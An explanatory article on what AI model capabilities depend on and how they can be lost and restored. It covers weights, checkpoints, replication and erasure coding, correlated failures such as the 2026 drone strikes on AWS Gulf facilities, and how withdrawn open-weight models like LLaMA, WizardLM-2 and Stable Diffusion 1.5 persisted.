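# Do the capabilities of AI systems survive destructive shocks?

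## What an AI capability depends on and what can destroy it

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do reliably, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a computer program. The capabilities of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, are stored in numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to text. Running the model also requires chips and power, and training a similar model from scratch requires data, far more chips and considerable expertise. A destructive shock, such as a missile strike, a fire, a mistyped command or a court order, usually removes some of these things and leaves others. How the capability can be restored depends on what was lost.

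The example here is K2-Horizon-375B, the largest of six language models that the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released in 2026. IFM is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates. K2-Horizon-375B is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. Only the developer and the hosts it chooses hold the weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish much beyond the weights, but IFM also published training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. MBZUAI calls this the largest fully open model release in AI history. Its openness makes it possible to give the size of parts that developers usually keep private.

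### Weights, training and inference

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) lists 379.167 billion weights for the model and a file of 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. The file would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive.

Inference means running the trained model to get answers from it. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. K2-Horizon-375B passes these numbers through 61 layers of calculations with its weights and produces a probability for each of about 250,000 possible next tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference reads the weights without changing them. Because K2-Horizon-375B is a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only about 23.6 billion of the weights. Different tokens need different weights, so the chips normally have to hold all of them.

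Training changes the weights. The training program feeds text to the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such round is called a step. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the K2 Team ran 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training added roughly 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and increased the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 to about 512,000 tokens.

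Post-training then improved the model at particular kinds of work. The team trained five separate versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training favours whatever succeeded. It merged the five into one, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, narrower set of data. It can add a new ability while weakening an older one, a loss called forgetting.

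A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from which work can resume. During the K2-Horizon run, the program wrote one about every 250 steps, or less than 0.06% of pre-training. The team deleted most older checkpoints to save space, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run also contain the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. K2-Horizon's algorithm, AdamW, keeps two of them: an average of the recent gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and an average of their squares. With the team's settings each step computes

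new average of gradients = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new gradient

new average of squares = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × new gradient squared

If each average takes four bytes, the optimizer state of this model fills about 3 terabytes, four times the released file. Inference does not use the optimizer state, and a training run can rebuild most of it. In the slower of the two averages, a gradient from 100 steps back keeps only 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%, of its original share. The K2 Team discarded all of the optimizer state in the middle of pre-training, when it switched to a new data mixture. The run continued from the weights alone, and the team raised the learning rate (the size of the shifts) back to its peak over 1,000 steps.

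### What the capability depends on

Running a model requires its weights file, software, chips and power. The software has to reproduce exactly how the model's layers connect, because without that description the file is just a long list of numbers. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, gives commands for starting K2-Horizon-375B in two inference programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B* page gives separate instructions, so some of the knowledge of how to run the model already exists outside IFM.

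IFM points to a set-up tested on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the 758-gigabyte file with room left for the calculations. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

The larger a model is, the wider the gap between the hardware needed to store it and the hardware needed to run it as a service. Kimi (2026), the product line of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi's model card gives a format of four bits per weight, so the file should come to about 1.4 terabytes, which still fits on one drive. To serve the model, however, Kimi recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators (AI chips). This is a recommendation for efficient service rather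 than a minimum, but few people who can store the file own anything close to that much hardware.

Producing the weights takes far more chips. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of 102.6 billion weights on 480 Nvidia B200 chips within three months. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of 688 billion weights, part of the South Korean government's programme for home-grown AI, on 512 chips of the same type in about 70 days.

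They also allow a rough estimate for bigger models, because the computation needed for training grows approximately with the number of weights used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. Solar Open uses 12 billion weights per token and planned for 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 6.7 times the computation, or about 3,200 B200 chips for three months at Solar Open's planned pace. The same calculation gives about 800 chips for K2-Horizon-375B. These numbers ignore differences in design and efficiency and could easily be off by half. Even with an error that large, producing a trillion weights would occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for months, while storing them at one byte each takes one terabyte.

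Training data takes more room than the weights. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of data for the K2-Horizon family, about 28 times the size of the flagship's weights file. Around 10 trillion tokens of it are synthetic, written by programs (largely other language models), so anyone who lost them could not collect them again from the web. The team also provides the programs that generate the mid- and post-training data. A closed or half-open developer may also depend on contracts for its data. The data for DeepSeek's V4 models includes public internet text, data licensed from outside suppliers, and question-and-answer pairs that DeepSeek's own researchers produce, according to the models' documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

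The training recipe is the code, settings, data mixture and order of stages that produced a model. For K2-Horizon it spans 17 code repositories, and the team added logs of 58 training runs. The settings take up only a few pages, and most of the work is in finding them. The K2 Team first aimed for a batch (the text processed in one step) of 67 million tokens, close to what an earlier DeepSeek model had used. It then used small models to compare scaled-down versions of this batch with batches half their size, testing each at nine learning rates. The smaller batches lowered training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, though on fresh text the gain was slight and in one case reversed. The team halved its target. Someone who has the recipe can use the chosen batch size without repeating these experiments.

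The people who know how to use all this are the hardest part to measure. They cannot yet explain some of what they know. While training V4, DeepSeek-AI's engineers met sudden jumps in the loss that came back even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint. Two techniques helped: using slightly older weights to choose which experts handle each token, and capping extreme values inside the network. *DeepSeek-V4* states that why these techniques work is not yet fully understood in theory. At IFM, when a jump kept recurring at the same step, an engineer had to judge how far to rewind. Some of this experience is recorded in publications, but a closed developer keeps its own in internal documents and its employees' heads.

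### Four kinds of loss

To a user, most failures look alike, because the model stops answering. The situations behind the silence differ a great deal.

A service is down when the machines that host it stop responding. DeepSeek offers V4 both as a hosted service and as weights that can be downloaded for free. If its data centres lost power, customers of the hosted service would be cut off within seconds, while a company running the downloaded weights on its own servers would still be able to use the model.

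Holding a model's weights is not enough to run it without the necessary chips, power and software. A university that has K2-Horizon-375B on a drive but no eight-chip server has lost the use of the model, even if another university with such a server can still run it.

A developer that loses the data, code, people or large chip cluster needed for further training can still run its model as before but cannot improve it. Users would notice nothing at first, but the model would become outdated because its knowledge ends where its training data ended. The loss can be partial, since anyone with the weights and a moderate number of chips can still fine-tune the model on new data, even without the original corpus.

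A model is lost when no usable copy of its weights remains. If there are several copies in different places, losing them all takes either a series of separate accidents or a common-cause loss, in which several copies are lost to one event, such as a war, a wrong command or a court order. The probability of losing every copy depends on how many there are and how independent they are of each other. An older checkpoint can also reduce the loss. If the final weights of K2-Horizon-375B vanished but the last checkpoint from mid-training survived, only the results of post-training would be missing. Post-training took the K2 Team 13.3 days of running time.

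### Which shock removes what

Physical destruction includes fires, floods and attacks, such as the 2026 strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex. Deletion can be accidental or ordered by a court or a government. Corruption means that a file still exists but some of its numbers are wrong, because of a failing disk, a software fault or deliberate tampering. Retraining counts as a shock when it overwrites abilities that somebody wanted to keep. Loss of chip supply may result from export controls, a blockade or the destruction of chip factories.

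| Shock | What it removes | What it leaves | Loss if there is no other copy or site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | Chips and power at the site; weights, software, data and recipe stored there; possibly staff | Copies, chips and people elsewhere | The model is gone |
| Accidental deletion | Weights, software, data or recipe, wherever the command reaches | Chips, power and people | The model is gone; if only data or recipe went, it cannot be improved |
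| Deletion by order | Weights, and data or recipe if the order names them, at everyone who obeys it | Chips, power and people; copies beyond the order's reach | The model is gone |
| Corruption | Part of the weights, or of the software or data | The undamaged remainder, chips, power, people | The model is partly or wholly gone |
| Retraining | The old weights, if the new ones replace the only copy | All the other dependencies | The earlier version is gone |
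| Loss of chip supply | New chips and replacements for broken ones | Weights, software, data, recipe, people and installed chips | The model cannot be improved; later it cannot be run |

Shocks differ in speed as well as reach. Physical destruction interrupts a service immediately, so the operator notices. A corrupted file can go unnoticed for weeks while scheduled backups copy it. A chip embargo acts slowly and should affect training well before inference, because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips at once, while K2-Horizon-375B runs on eight.

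### Three ways back

Restoring a capability means loading an intact copy of the weights. This requires the copy, a way to check that it is intact, the software to run it, and enough chips for inference. It does not require the training data, the training recipe or the people who trained the model. Engineers usually check the copy with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. Copying the 758 gigabytes of K2-Horizon-375B over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about ten minutes.

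Repairing a capability means restoring it from weights that are partly damaged or overwritten. This requires tests that show which abilities have suffered, and usually some suitable training data and chips for training. Training takes more memory than inference. The K2 Team's program kept a four-byte working copy of each weight. With the two averages of the optimizer state, at four bytes each, the total is 4.5 terabytes, so continuing to train all the weights would take at least five servers of a kind that can run the model alone. Methods that adjust only a small number of added weights need less memory.

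Regenerating a capability means producing it again by training a new model. This requires data, a training recipe, people, and weeks or months of chip time, but no copy of the old weights. If another capable model survives, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can replace part of the data. DeepSeek-AI already uses distillation in ordinary production to train a single V4 model on the outputs of more than ten specialised models.

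A regenerated model will normally have similar capabilities to the lost one, but every parameter will be different. One reason is that chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different result, and these differences grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps. DeepSeek-AI wrote its training programs to keep the order of addition fixed, mainly so that its engineers could trace faults. With programs like these, the same type of chips, and the same data in the same sequence, a developer could in principle reproduce the identical file, but would have to pay for the full training run again.

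## How likely it is that every copy of the weights is lost

Copies of a model's weights are cheap to store. The chance of losing every copy depends less on how many there are than on whether a single event could destroy them all.

### Copies, fragments and checksums

The simplest protection is replication. The storage system writes the same file to several machines and can recover it from any one of them. When a machine fails, the system copies the file from a remaining machine to a new one to restore the number of copies. A file stored on three machines survives the loss of any two, but takes three times the space.

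Erasure coding gives similar protection in less space. The system cuts the file into k fragments and computes extra ones from them, making n in total, so that any k of the n fragments rebuild the file. The idea is easiest to see with a straight line, which any two of its points determine. Suppose the data are the numbers 5 and 7:

1. The system treats them as the heights of a line at positions 1 and 2. That line is y = 2x + 3.
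2. It computes the heights at positions 3 and 4, which are 9 and 11.
3. It stores 5, 7, 9 and 11 on four different disks.
4. If the disks with 5 and 7 both fail, the points (3, 9) and (4, 11) give the same line, and its heights at positions 1 and 2 are again 5 and 7.

Here k is 2 and n is 4. For k = 6, a curve determined by six points replaces the line. Real systems also use a special arithmetic in which every result fits into a fixed number of bits. With six data fragments and three extra ones, each fragment of the K2-Horizon-375B file would hold about 126 gigabytes. All nine together would take 1,137 gigabytes, half as much as three full copies, and the file would survive the loss of any three fragments.

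Neither method helps if a machine returns wrong data and nobody notices. Disks occasionally cause such errors, as do faulty cables, memory chips and programs. The system therefore computes and records a checksum for each block of data when it first writes the block. In a routine called scrubbing, a background program later rereads each block, recomputes its checksum and compares it with the recorded one. If the two differ, the program discards the block and rebuilds it from another copy or from k good fragments. The checksum also shows which copy is right when two copies differ.

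In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010) reported that between one in ten million and one in a million older blocks scrubbed at Google no longer matched their checksums, mostly on a small number of disks. A weights file of a million blocks would therefore contain, on average, between 0.1 and 1 bad blocks. If two copies decayed independently at the higher rate, the chance that the same block was bad in both would be about one in a million. Such decay threatens a model mainly when there is only one copy or when nobody checks the copies for errors.

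### The arithmetic of losing everything

Let p be the probability that a given copy disappears within a year, and suppose that nobody replaces it before the year is over. If the n copies fail independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

chance of total loss = pⁿ

If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The weights can also be stored as nine fragments, any six of which are enough to recover them. If each fragment independently has the same 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing four or more, and therefore the weights, is 1.2 in a million.

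Replacing lost copies quickly improves the odds enormously, again as long as failures are independent. For three copies restored one at a time, a formula that Ford and colleagues derive comes to

average time until total loss ≈ r² / (6 × p³)

where p is now the rate at which each copy fails per year and r is the number of replacements the system could complete in a year. If a replacement takes a week, r is 52 and the average time is about 450 million years.

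Such numbers are too good to be true, because copies share dangers. Two drives may stand in the same building, and two buildings may depend on the same administrator's password. Let b be the share of p that comes from events that destroy all the copies together. There are then two ways to lose everything. Either the shared event happens, with probability b × p, or each copy fails for a reason of its own, with probability (1 − b) × p each:

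chance of total loss ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)ⁿ

The number of copies affects only the second term. With p = 1%, b = 10% and three copies, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000007. The probability of losing all three copies is therefore about one in a thousand, a thousand times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

| Copies | No shared risk | 1% of the risk shared | 10% of the risk shared |
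|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, the fourth copy barely reduces the chance of total loss. Replacing lost copies quickly does not help against the shared event either, because no copy survives to replace them from. Moving one of the three copies out of the event's reach helps much more. The shared event then destroys only two copies, and total loss also requires the distant copy to fail, which has a 1% chance. The chance of losing all three falls to about one in 93,000.

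A yearly chance of one in a thousand of losing every copy adds up to about 3% over 30 years. An owner who wants a yearly chance of one in a million has to keep the risk shared by all copies below that level too. With p = 1%, this means that less than 0.01% of the risk can be shared.

### Failures in bursts at Google

The numbers above are made up for illustration. Ford and colleagues studied real failures, using a year of records from tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. They grouped failures into bursts, in which each failure came within two minutes of the one before. About 37% of all machine failures belonged to a burst of at least two. If the failures had been unrelated, only about 8% would have fallen into such a burst by chance. Some bursts were sudden, as after a power cut, while others spread machine by machine as engineers rolled out an upgrade.

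The team then calculated how long a piece of data would stay available on average, once with the bursts and once on the assumption that the same number of failures struck independently. In years, the results come to roughly this:

| Protection inside one cluster | If failures were independent | With the observed bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 copies | 1,400 | 400 |
| 3 copies | 3.7 million | 19,000 |
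| 4 copies | 7.5 billion | 380,000 |
| Any 6 of 9 fragments | 14 billion | 28,000 |

Assuming that failures are independent overstates the time to loss about 200-fold for three copies and almost 500,000-fold for the fragments. Schemes that appear safer in such calculations depend more on this assumption.

These figures are times until data become unreachable, usually for a while, and not the chance of losing a file for good. The study counted only interruptions of 15 minutes or more. The figures also show that the simple formula can be too pessimistic. A fourth copy still lengthened them about 20-fold at Google, because most bursts of failures hit only a fraction of the machines, whereas the formula assumes that a shared event destroys everything. Ford and colleagues cite a warning in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006)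 that a model with only one size of burst can be badly wrong. The formula's assumption is about right, though, for a fire or a missile strike in a single building.

Faster repair improved availability only slightly when the bursts were included. For the six-of-nine scheme, cutting repair time by 90% reduced unavailability by only 6%. If failures were independent, a 10% cut would reduce it by 19%. More reliable disks also helped little. With three copies, 10% fewer disk failures raised availability by less than 1.5%.

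In the model, four copies split evenly between two data centres lasted about 30 million years if data took a day to recover from the other site, compared with 380,000 years for four copies in one cluster. But this calculation assumes that the two data centres fail independently and share no power plant or network link. In 2026, drones in the Gulf proved a similar assumption wrong.

### The AWS losses in the Gulf

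Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides its network into regions, and each region into availability zones of one or more data centres. A customer can keep data in a single zone or use a service that spreads it across the region's zones. S3, AWS's main storage service, spreads data this way, and AWS designed it to survive the complete loss of one zone.

On 1 March 2026, objects struck a data centre in one of the three zones of the UAE region and started a fire, according to the public status log of AWS (2026). The fire department cut the power. The storage service S3 kept working normally, as designed. About 17 hours later, AWS reported trouble in a second zone, and from then on customers had great difficulty reading or writing data. The company confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Water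 used to put out the fires caused some of the damage.

If each of the three UAE zones had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of damage this serious, the chance of two suffering it in the same year would have been about three in a million. During the war, two suffered it in less than a day. The target was also chosen deliberately. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, days after Iran had warned that it could target American companies in the Gulf. If an attacker picks sites by their owner, copies with the same owner share a risk even when they are hundreds of kilometres apart.

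For months customers could not tell whether their data still existed. Within two days of the first strike, S3 in the UAE was accepting new files and returning them correctly, but access to many older files depended on repairing the buildings. An attack in April disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone to lose power. Work on the other two UAE zones continued. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* calls this an acknowledgement of permanent loss.

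The AWS statements cover customer data in general and do not mention model weights. According to AWS, most customers in Bahrain moved their work elsewhere in the weeks between the first damage and the second, and most in the UAE were able to restore backups in other regions or copy what was still accessible. Customers who had neither moved their data nor kept a copy outside Bahrain lost it, regardless of how many zones there had stored it.

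Some firms depended on AWS indirectly. The database company MongoDB runs its customers' databases on AWS machines, among others. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) records that on 3 September the company told users they could not move databases in Bahrain to another region, back them up or restore them. A firm that bought storage from AWS and a database from MongoDB, both in Bahrain, would have had two suppliers exposed to the same danger.

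Weeks of warning are more than an owner needs to save a weights file, because a fast connection can copy it abroad in minutes. Even the 17 hours between the two UAE failures would have been enough for an owner who acted immediately. Waiting for the second strike would have been a mistake, because the tools for managing data in the region had stopped working properly by then. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* also quotes a technology executive who thinks moving data abroad is harder in countries that require it to stay inside their borders. If a law keeps every copy of a national model at home, a war at home becomes part of b.

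### The fire in South Korea

In September 2025 a fire broke out in Daejeon at the National Information Resources Service, which runs much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and operators switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Only one of the 96, G-Drive, had no backed-up data. Each official could store up to 30 gigabytes of working files there, 858 terabytes in all.

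Asia Business Daily reported in *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* that the ministry in charge considered G-Drive virtually unrecoverable. One official described it as "large-capacity, low-performance storage". With only one copy, as in this case, p is also the chance of total loss, however large b is. Size would not justify keeping only one copy of a model's weights, though, because G-Drive held as much data as 1,100 copies of K2-Horizon-375B.

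The other 95 systems show that restoring a system takes more than a backup. Six days after the fire, on the morning of 2 October, engineers had brought back 110 of the 647 systems, or 17%. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites figures from a governing-party lawmaker's office showing that none of the 96 destroyed systems had a disaster-recovery system, meaning a second set of servers ready to take over. The same figures cast doubt on an official claim that more than 60% of systems had daily backups. An AI model would be in a similar position to a backed-up system without spare servers if its weights file survived but there were no servers to run it on.

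Such fires are not especially rare. The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) describes one at a data centre in India, after which a company feared losing more than 20 years of business data.

Such cases do not provide enough data to calculate p and b for a real model. Perspectives' *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a blog post about the Google study, points out that records of past failures are a poor guide to very rare events, and gives the attack on the World Trade Center as an example. Google's records from before 2010 would not have helped anyone predict drone strikes on data centres. The absence of reported losses is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If 1,000 models had each existed for a year without a total loss, the yearly risk for each model could still be 0.3%, because at that risk there would be no losses about one time in twenty.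 A company that lost the weights of an old closed model would also have little reason to announce it.

### Errors that spread from copy to copy

Replication protects against machine failure, but a wrong command could delete every copy, including distant ones that a fire or drone attack would not reach. Suppose a clean-up program deletes old checkpoints to save space, and a mistake in its settings makes it select the final one. If the storage system keeps its copies synchronised, it will, as designed, apply the deletion to all of them within seconds.

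Corruption can spread in the same way. If a program damages the weights before the system computes their checksum, the checksum will match the damaged file, and scrubbing will find no errors in copies of that file. The owner has to test the model to discover the problem, and by then scheduled backups may have overwritten the last good version. Keeping several generations of backups helps if the oldest predates the damage.

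Copies can also be lost to deliberate attack. Ransomware criminals break into a network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key, so they have good reason to look for the backups first. If one administrator account can reach all the copies, so can anyone who steals its password. Ten copies under one account therefore have a large b in the formula, even if they are on five continents.

The remedy is a copy that no online command can change. There are two ways to make one:

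- An offline copy sits on a medium with no connection to any network, such as a tape on a shelf or an unplugged drive. Someone has to walk over and connect it before any program can touch it.
- An unalterable copy stays online, but the storage service refuses to overwrite or delete it before a fixed date, whoever gives the order.

An unalterable online copy is more convenient than a tape, and the owner can test it at any time, but it depends on the service that holds it. Such a copy in Bahrain would have been lost along with every other file held only there, while a tape in another country would have survived both the drones and the wrong command. Suppose an error has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out all the online copies, and the tape turns out to be unreadable in 2% of cases. If the two failures are independent, they would occur together about once in 50,000 years.

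Each additional offline copy of a closed model adds to the cost of tape and is one more copy that somebody could steal. The developer can encrypt the copies, but then the key is as valuable as the weights. If the only key is in one safe, a fire that destroys it makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The developer can avoid this by using the arithmetic of erasure coding to split the key into, say, five pieces, so that any three restore it and two reveal nothing, and giving the pieces to people in different places.

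A court order to delete the weights is harder to guard against, because the people who control the offline copy have to obey it too. Only copies held by others would then remain.

### How long the storage media last

Scrubbing programs cannot read a tape on a shelf, so ageing of the medium matters more for offline copies than for copies in a data centre.

Hard disks store data as magnetic patterns on spinning platters. Google's disks failed on average once in 10 to 50 years of operation, and other studies that Ford and colleagues cite found that operators replaced 2% to 4% of their disks each year. These rates come from large populations of disks in service, so they do not mean that a single disk lasts 50 years. An unplugged disk wears less, but its motor and bearings can still seize, which leaves the data on the platters but hard to read.

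Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives and USB sticks, stores data as small electric charges that slowly leak away. A drive with power can refresh them. Without power, a heavily used drive may hold its data for only months to about a year, and heat shortens this. Flash is therefore a poor choice for storing weights unpowered for long periods, though it is excellent for running a model.

Tape is the usual medium for archives. Manufacturers typically rate cartridges for about 30 years in a cool, dry room. The drives are the weaker point, because a new tape drive usually reads only the last generation or two of cartridges. An intact cartridge is of little use if no compatible drive still works.

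Glass should, in theory, last longest. Microsoft researchers have used lasers to write data as tiny marks inside glass plates, which neither magnets nor moderate heat will erase. They expect the marks to remain readable for thousands of years, extrapolating from ageing tests at high temperature. Reading the plates requires a special microscope and software to decode the images.

Differences in how long storage media last matter less than they seem to for most owners, because a weights file is small enough to copy onto new media every few years and check against its checksum each time. Long-lived media become important if nobody is left to make those copies, for example after a developer goes bankrupt. In that case, the software for running the model should be stored with the weights.

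## Who holds copies of released and closed models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist, because people may have stored them on rented servers, university clusters or personal drives without having to tell anyone. This makes an open-weight model very hard to destroy on purpose, although nobody has to keep it. The developer of a closed model can in principle list every copy, because they should all be on machines that it or its chosen hosts control. A closed model can disappear if that one company deletes it or fails to look after it.

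### Three attempts to withdraw a model

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how the models then spread through torrents. A torrent needs no central server because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single host to ask to remove the files. At two bytes per weight, all four models together take only about 236 gigabytes.

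Meta sought takedowns from the websites it could reach, including Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face took down pages offering the weights. A staff member there, osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, posted Meta's request publicly on another page and asked both sides to comment. In a copyright notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded that GitHub remove llama-dl, a small program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and all the copies users had made of it, 403 repositories in total. The takedowns removed web pages and a convenient download tool but did not affect the torrents or the files people already had on their own computers.

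The second case began on 15 April 2024, when a Microsoft team called WizardLM officially released two versions of its model WizardLM-2, with the weights free to download, and deleted them a few hours later. In a post on Hugging Face, the team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for abusive output, and would release the model again once the test was done. By then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. They were allowed to, because the team had chosen the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution and which the owner cannot revoke.

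The team also hid its older work. Hugging Face told users that all of WizardLM's models and datasets had become private, that people had been downloading the models more than 100,000 times a month, and that some demonstrations built on them would fail. A copy of the larger WizardLM-2 model, which has 141 billion weights, was still online in July 2026. Its page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, uploaded by the user alpindale, showed 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. The team could no longer withdraw the two WizardLM-2 models it had posted, even though they had been public for only a few hours. It had announced a third version, with 70 billion weights, for the following days but had not yet posted it, so outsiders had nothing to copy.

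In August 2024, the New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public since 2022, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images in LAION, an index of online pictures used to train such generators, and one of the researchers, David Thiel, wanted the affected models out of circulation. But Runway told reporters that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

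The model stayed in circulation after Runway removed it. In November 2025 Hugging Face listed a community copy with 2.36 million downloads, apparently for a single month. A second copy, described in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026. Runway's removal did break the old address. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train the model on new pictures and asked for access because the page returned an error. Another user supplied the address of a copy.

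People who use a copy have to trust whoever uploaded it. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes its archived file as identical to Runway's original, with the same checksum. Anyone who noted the checksum before the deletion can verify this, but others could not easily tell a faithful copy from an altered one. The archive also holds a version converted to a more compact number format, which is good enough for most purposes but has a different checksum.

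All three models were popular, so many people had reason to save them. Far more obscure models can also survive if their users expect a ban or react to one quickly. After pressure from payment companies, the sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. People had used these models to make sexual images without consent, so their survival is not a good outcome, but it shows that a ban on one site achieves little when users have their own copies.

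### How far downloads depend on Hugging Face

The rescued copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are on Hugging Face, the same site the originals disappeared from. Users have uploaded more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets there, and over 200,000 companies use the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. In the loss formula, all copies on the site share a risk, even if different people uploaded them.

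Nvidia is also buying the site, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expects competition authorities to examine the deal and suggests that rival chip designers may rely on the site less. Their models would be safer if they moved them elsewhere but left copies on the site. If everyone stayed, Nvidia's decisions about storage, moderation and cost would affect most publicly available models.

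If Hugging Face shut down overnight, well-known models would still be on thousands of private machines and on other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Programs that fetch a model by its Hugging Face address would stop working until somebody changed the address, and users would lose documentation and old versions. The models lost permanently would mostly be ones that hardly anyone had downloaded.

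Many released models are variations on a few originals. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them (90.1%) derive from 161 base models. Saving a few hundred files would therefore preserve the starting point of most of these models, though not what later developers added. This concentration is also a drawback, because some developers publish only the small set of weights they added, which are useless if the base model disappears.

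### What studies of vanished models and datasets find

Few models seem to have disappeared from Hugging Face so far. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) randomly sampled 379 language models and could not open three of them, possibly because their owners had deleted or renamed them. That is under 1%, but the figure covers a short period on a growing and well-funded site, so we can't use it to predict how many models will remain in 20 years.

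Older research material has fared worse. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) checked the links to code and data in published papers. Of the links in papers from 2017, 29.8% no longer worked, compared with 4.8% for 2022. Among links to temporary file-sharing drives, 32.6% were dead, compared with 11.8% of links to personal homepages. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) checked 186 links to datasets for recommendation programs and found that 12.4% were broken.

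Copies of a dataset may survive after its public link stops working. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) looked into why collections of software faults had become unavailable. Of eight cases, four were on institutional web pages that no longer loaded, two had disappeared from a hosting service, and one was behind a shortened link that had stopped working. The owners of the eighth had lost it by accident. Someone may well still have copies of the other seven, but outsiders have no way to find them.

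Datasets can also outlive an official withdrawal, as the three models did. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, after its withdrawal. The paper's own search found only four by December 2022, although it may have used a different method. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that owners often withdraw a dataset without explaining why or telling people to stop using it, so some researchers may keep using one because they never heard of the withdrawal.

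Models that people can use only through a hosting service become unavailable much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models through one such service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were gone from the service, and nobody could repeat the study as designed. This was only one service, and a model missing there may still exist elsewhere. The paper also describes two researchers who could not rerun the prompts from their own published work after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, a model whose weights outsiders did not have.

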